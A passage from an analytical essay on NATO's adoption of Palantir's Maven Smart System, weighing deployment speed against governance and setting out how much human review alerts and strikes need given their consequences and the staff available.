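Vice Admiral James Morley was more tentative in March, shortly before his command in Norfolk, Virginia, was due to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System. "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us", he said in an interview for *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System* (Rozouvan, 2026). He wanted AI to improve decisions under clear constraints, and urged NATO to take care in how it enters data into the system and extracts them.

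These views conflict less than they appear to. Lubecke was talking mainly about moving data, and his own tag shows that a machine can apply a rule without noticeable delay once someone has written it. The two men do disagree about whether to connect systems before the rules exist, and NATO's record partly supports both. NATO bought MSS NATO in six months, while the certification standard missed its first deadline, so waiting for governance might have left the headquarters with no system. But the system went into service with no published standard for judging its answers.

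Both sides also worry about miscalculation. Lubecke fears that an enemy will misjudge a NATO that has fallen behind. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, argues that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability but leaves more room for human error and miscalculation. Either could be right about a given crisis, because responding slowly to a real attack or quickly to a staged one could start or lose a war.

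How much review is sensible depends on what happens if the system is wrong. If a false alarm leads a machine to order a second satellite image, NATO loses the price of the image, so no officer needs to approve the order. A strike on a building cannot be undone, and the building will usually still be there in an hour, so a person should examine the evidence first. An incoming missile may leave no time for that, so people would have to do most of their checking beforehand, by testing the system and limiting when it may act.

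Review also has to fit the staff available. If a headquarters receives 200 alerts in an eight-hour shift and each takes five minutes to check properly, checking them all takes nearly 17 hours of work, which requires three analysts who do nothing else. With only one analyst, the headquarters can cut the number of alerts, accept that most will go unchecked, or decide in advance which ones a person must see. Lubecke's phrase "when they have to" doesn't specify which alerts those are, and a duty officer should not have to decide that for the first time during an attack.
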